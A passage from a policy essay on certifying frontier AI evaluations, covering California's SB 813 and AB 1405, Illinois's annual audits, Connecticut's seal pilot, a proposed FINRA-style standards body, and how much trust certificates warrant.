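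| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Large frontier developers, every six months | Organisations licensed through the Commerce Department | Whether the developer is mitigating catastrophic risks | Not in force |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one. An IVO can accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

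The state's Government Operations Agency has to consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know how the tests work, but their employers would benefit from easy standards.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed alongside SB 813, has more to say about what an auditor must report. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. This is very close to the "access" and "exclusions" parts of the certificate above. The auditor must also sign and date the report, keep its supporting documents for at least ten years, and refuse to audit its own work. (Licensed accountants can largely follow their own profession's rules instead.)

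But the auditor gives this report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. A buyer may therefore hear that an audit took place without learning that the auditor never saw the logs.

Both California laws also define an audit in terms of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A certificate for the biology test would count only if the test was one of these. It might be, because California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the developer may have promised in its framework to run the test.

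Illinois goes furthest because it requires annual outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not. The Illinois act applies from January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, states that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's attorney general also receives the results.

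However, the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework. If the framework promises a biology test with a plain prompt and one attempt per question, a developer that runs that test has complied. Schwab made the same criticism of New York's RAISE Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects that the framework must cover, including risk assessment and outside evaluations, so a developer can't omit them, but it may still be vague about how thoroughly it will test.

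Connecticut is testing a voluntary scheme in which companies can earn "seals of approval" over four years (Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*). Fathom, which campaigned for the scheme, says the approved organisations will assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. A seal on a product is a much broader statement than a certificate for one evaluation, and it leaves no room for exclusions. The July 2027 start date in BABL AI (2026) comes from the first version of the pilot, which the legislature then replaced with a substantially similar one (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A state-appointed evaluator will report on the pilot, which could provide some of the first evidence on whether buyers take such seals into account.

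The FRONTIER AI Act has supporters in both parties in Congress, but Kalkar and colleagues list it as still a proposal. Its six-month assessment cycle would be twice as frequent as Illinois's. If a developer released a new version every month, five out of six releases would still not get their own assessment, unless the assessors also looked at updates. California may also go further. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on requiring embedded evaluators and setting standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

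Two voluntary arrangements also call for outside evaluators or auditors. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. A company can cite its compliance with the code when it has to show that it meets the EU's AI Act. In the US, six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes an external auditor. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so the effect of an auditor's report depends entirely on how the company and the public respond to it.

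### What would a court do with a certificate?

Suppose somebody uses the certified biology model in an attack, and the victims sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. Under an early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, and the victims would have needed evidence to overturn that presumption.

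The enacted law gives a certificate much less weight. In a lawsuit claiming that an AI model caused harm, an audit against one of the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law also does not make a developer liable solely for failing to comply with one of those standards.

This change probably makes certificates more reliable. A presumption of reasonable care could have saved a developer hundreds of millions of dollars in a single case, which would have given it a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. But certification under SB 813 is voluntary, and fewer developers will seek it with a smaller legal reward.

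A detailed certificate could also help the victims. If its scope excludes planning and the attacker used the model mostly for planning, the developer can't easily claim that anyone had checked that risk. The working papers might show that the certifier recommended more attempts per question and the developer refused. A developer that expects to be sued might therefore prefer a less thorough audit, which is another reason for someone other than the developer to choose the certifier.

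Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's new act, so victims cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about 23 minutes of sales. Such a company may worry more about the published audit summary than the fine, because customers and insurers will read it.

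### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The leading proposals for a national scheme would have one body handle certification instead of competing certifiers. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

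*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes Hassabis's plan for a body that would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the US. Days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

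Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so a developer that used the full period would give the body roughly the 20 business days that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs. SecureBio had only four days with Astra. The schedule would still be tight if the body also had to write its own tests for each model. The body could save time by starting from a certified developer test and concentrating on whatever the certificate excludes.

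Nguyen and colleagues think the FINRA model could work, but they list several unresolved problems. FINRA requires its board to have more public members than industry representatives, but the public members may also develop conflicts of interest over time. FINRA's findings have never been national security assets, whereas a body with early access to every frontier model would be a major target for spies. Foreign governments may not accept the judgment of an American body funded by American companies. The body would also need guaranteed access to the models.

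Nguyen and colleagues would divide up work that a single body might otherwise do. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would fund shared testing tools and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. SB 813, by contrast, puts company engineers in the working groups on standards. Nguyen and colleagues would also disclose results in tiers, with unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. A certifier could use the same tiers for the biology test, since a buyer needs the rating and the exclusions but not the questions.

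They challenge the certificate described above most directly by proposing to certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of "snapshots", each a single benchmark result for one model at one time. A process certificate would last longer and would not lapse with every update. But it might cover only the design of the developer's procedure, as FTSE Russell's assurance report does for its controls, and not show whether the developer followed that procedure for a particular release. A regulator would probably want an annual certificate for the process and a short-lived one for each important result.

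### Would certificates mislead people?

Some people think it is too early to certify anything. In an early paper published under its former name, AISI wrote that the science seemed "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification. It has since helped write international guidance for evaluators, but that guidance still has large gaps. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but it is right about the standards. Nguyen and colleagues want a national body soon, but they also say that its early evaluations should carry only provisional confidence.

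The answer depends on what certification means. AISI used it to mean a confident assurance that a system is safe. Nobody can honestly give that assurance today, and the certificate for the biology test doesn't try to. But AISI also listed independent verification of companies' claims among the benefits of outside testing. Checking that a stated version of a model scored 36% with stated tools doesn't require a mature science of catastrophic risk.

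How much a reader learns from such a certificate depends on the certifier. Suppose 80% of developers' tests are sound, and a certifier approves 95% of the sound tests and 20% of the weak ones. The chance that a certified test is sound is:

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95

The certificate raises the reader's confidence from 80% to 95%. If the certifier instead approves 80% of the weak tests, confidence rises only to about 83%, and the certificate is nearly worthless.

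A certificate can do harm if people rely on it instead of checking for themselves. If a government institute examines 100 developers' tests and catches 60% of the 20 weak ones, it wrongly relies on eight. If it stopped checking and trusted a certifier instead, it would rely on four weak tests with the good certifier and 16 with the lenient one. The institute is worse off relying on the certificate whenever the certifier misses a larger share of weak tests than the institute would. An ordinary buyer can't examine the tests, so it has less to lose by trusting a certificate. Regulators and government institutes should keep doing some checks of their own, at least until a certifier has a track record.

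Readers may also wrongly take "certified evaluation" to mean "safe model". Suppose experts think there is a 70% chance that a model with a low score on a sound biology test can't help an attacker. Even a perfect certifier can't reduce the remaining 30% of doubt, because it comes from the difference between answering questions and working in a laboratory. Yet the public seems ready to trust outside verifiers. In a survey by Fathom that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, although few respondents can have known how an IVO would work.

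A developer could exploit trust in a certificate without misstating what it says. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both California laws, worries that companies may test their models for show, to reassure the public. A hospital buying a medical assistant might see "independently certified" in the sales material and assume someone had checked the medical advice, when the certificate covered only biological weapons.

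If certification waits until the science is better, developers will keep publishing their own results, and buyers will keep reading them. An uncertified score of 42 from a test that elicited the model's capabilities poorly also reassures buyers, and nobody has had to list what it leaves out. A narrow certificate with an expiry date is better, provided people see it with its limits stated.

AB 1405 only partly ensures this. From 2029, auditors must display their state registration number in all advertising for these audits. The state must explain on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the law does not require the advertisements to say so. A better rule would require a developer that mentions a certificate to print the certified claim, the exclusions and the expiry date beside it.
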